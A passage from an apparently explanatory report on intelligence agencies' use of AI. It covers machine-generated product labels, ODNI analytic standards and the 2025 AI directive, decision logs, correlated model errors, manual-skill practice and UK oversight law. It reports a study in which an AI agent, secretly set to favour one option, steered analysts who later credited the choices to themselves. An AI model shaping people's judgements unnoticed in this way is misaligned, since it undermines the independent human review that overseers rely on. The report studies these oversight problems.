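| Varied tools and sources | A miss by one of them | They all miss the same thing |
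| Regular work without the tools | Loss of skill | There are too few analysts for the volume |
| Legal oversight | Unjustified intrusion | The agency can't work without the tool |

In 2025, NGA was already labelling some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* (2025). Whitworth said the label lets commanders, the defence secretary and the president know that the product "has not been touched by human hands", so they can ask further questions. The label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. Software fills it in from information about the product.

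Compared with the opinion article mentioned earlier, his account is stronger evidence that some machine-made products reach senior officials without human review. For some products, NGA seems to have carried out Cardillo's plan to drop the expert's approval.

NGA has not released the label's full text or any test of whether readers treat labelled products differently. A commander with ten minutes to decide may have no way to act on the warning. Readers might also stop noticing the label once most products carry it, and an analyst who repeats a labelled finding in her own report could omit the label.

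### Analytic standards and the AI directive

American intelligence agencies share standards for analysis because of earlier failures. The US government's National Intelligence University (NIU) traces the standards to the attacks of September 2001 and a mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which used terms for confidence without explaining them. Congress then required evaluations of analysts' work. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued Directive 203. According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the current version has five general standards and nine more detailed ones for "tradecraft", or working methods. Among other things, analysts have to identify the sources and methods behind a judgement and describe what affects their quality, such as age or possible deception (ODNI's *ICD 203*).

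A reviewer applying these rules could catch an AI summary that cites no sources, but not a report that a filter withheld. There is also only limited evidence that the standards work. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questioned the scale ODNI uses to grade products against the standards. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2019) reported in *Better Together* that individual raters applied the standards unreliably and that agencies would need to combine several raters' scores.

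An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards suit an age of scarce, secret information and long written reports. It says they should cover the data given to an AI, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. It also suggests that AI could test alternative hypotheses on a scale that analysts never had time for. That might help, though the manual version of this technique has a mixed record. When Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested it on 50 intelligence analysts in 2019, it did not reliably reduce bias and may have made some judgements less consistent.

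The newer directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers the tools themselves. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected shifts in performance and register each model. They must give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously affect another agency's work. They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Analysts remain responsible for their conclusions and must be able to challenge, reject or replace what the AI suggests.

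Regular tests are the right remedy for silent failures, such as when the name-search tool stopped matching spellings. But each agency decides how often to test, and it can waive the minimum risk-management practices if it reports the waiver within three days. Analysts also have the right to reject an output, but that does little to help one who has only 20 seconds to decide.

The directive does not require agencies to keep a manual fallback, retain a minimum number of trained analysts or have analysts practise working without the tools. An agency could comply fully and still be unable to work when a tool failed. Meanwhile, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered agencies to buy AI faster, according to ExecutiveBiz.

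### Recording what the machine contributed

Analysts' memories are a poor guide to how much a tool influenced them. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes an Anthropic study in which 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each made five decisions between two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of cost. The researchers secretly chose at random which option the agent would favour. The analysts followed the agent almost every time, yet about half of those surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's.

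The analysts made no mistake by following the agent, because either option was reasonable. But if a whole agency used the same agent, its analysts could all make the same choices, each believing they had chosen independently.

An automatic record would show where those choices came from. Daniel Suitor of Legion Intelligence, a company that sells AI systems to agencies, wants each product to carry a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected (ExecutiveBiz, *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, 2026). He points out that if an analyst pastes only part of a report into an AI tool, a reviewer cannot tell what she left out. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further and proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable log of the whole analysis.

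Logs make it much easier to investigate a failure, but they prevent errors only if somebody reads them. An office without time to read all its intercepts may well not have time to read all its logs either, so it would probably have to check only a sample of them.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Among these safeguards, asking people to decide before they see the tool's answer has some of the best experimental support. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think, which were delaying the AI's answer and letting people choose whether to see it. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary of the results, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people most disliked the ones that worked best.

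Ashktorab and colleagues had less success when they tried similar methods with written answers. The methods improved overall quality but did not significantly reduce the harm from facts the model had invented. Participants who had been required to write their own answer first used more of the model's text once that requirement was lifted, perhaps to make up for the earlier effort.

Having analysts judge each item before they see the tool's answer also uses up the time that the tool saves. If an item takes 60 seconds by hand and 15 with the tool, doing both takes 75, which is slower than working without the tool. Doing both for only one item in ten raises the average to 21 seconds. Ten analysts could then handle about 1,700 items an hour, compared with 2,400 if they never judged first and 600 without the tool. The agency would also get a steady supply of independent answers for measuring reliance.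 However, this safeguard doesn't help with items that a filter has withheld or messages in a language the analyst can't read.

### Varied tools and sources

If two detectors each miss 10% of launchers and their misses are unrelated, an analyst who opens everything that either one flags will miss only 1%. If the second detector also misses four-fifths of the launchers that the first one misses, she will miss 8%. In both cases, the second detector adds false alarms.

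Models from different companies may be less independent than they look. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call the wider problem algorithmic monoculture, in which shared models remove the variety of thinking that lets people notice what the models cannot. Buying from several suppliers, as the CIA wants to do, protects an agency well if one withdraws, but less well against errors the models share.

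A different kind of source probably provides a more independent check than another model reading the same data. Even when Hamas could hide from phone interception, a Shin Bet informant in Gaza was warning of an attack. But *Espionage in Our AI Future*, a 2026 essay in the CIA's journal, notes that discussion of AI has focused much less on human sources than on analysis.

### Practice with the tools switched off

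Other professions already practise working without their tools. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly in case an attack disabled satellite navigation. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate way to assess whether pilots kept their manual skills. Intelligence agencies would have to test whether analysts kept their skills, as well as telling them to practise.

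If one analyst in the office with 20 analysts practiced working by hand each day, in rotation, capacity would fall by about 4%, from 4,800 items an hour to roughly 4,600, which is still more than the 4,000 that arrive. Each analyst would practice one day every four working weeks. Nobody has shown how much practice analysts need, and the pilots' trouble with mental tasks suggests that a routine exercise might preserve the wrong skills.

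Even perfect practice would only slightly reduce this office's dependence on the tool. Without it, the analysts could examine 30% of the load instead of 22.5%, but there would still be too few of them to examine the rest.

### Legal oversight in Britain

Britain has a detailed surveillance law but few rules written for the intelligence agencies' use of AI. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and a judicial commissioner must normally both approve an interception warrant, and the commissioner's office inspects the agencies. Approvers and inspectors judge whether an intrusion is necessary and proportionate. An inspector could find every search justified without learning what the software missed or whether the agency could work without it.

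The Data Protection Act 2018, as passed, barred the intelligence agencies from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that significantly affect someone, with exceptions including one for national security. The rule might not apply if a person briefly checked the decision. A filter's failure to flag someone would probably not count as a decision about that person.

Oversight can also be slow. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about the agencies ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held people's data between 2014 and 2019. The commissioner learned the full extent of the problem only when MI5 reported it. An inspector looking for a fault in a model that gives no warning would depend even more on what the agency disclosed.

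Verdict, citing the Guardian, reported that the agencies had lobbied for less regulation of AI around the time of another Anderson review, which recommended weaker safeguards for some large datasets. Parliament adopted a version of that recommendation in 2024. In its *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025), Privacy International said that the government had missed chances for nearly a decade to create a legal basis for AI tools. Sir Brian Leveson, the investigatory powers commissioner, warned that AI could widen the scope of surveillance, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*.

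Protecting privacy can conflict with checking the tools. In a study for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva noted that AI might reduce intrusion by leaving less personal data for people to read. But to find out what a filter misses, an analyst has to read messages it marked irrelevant, and nearly all of them will come from people of no interest to the agency.
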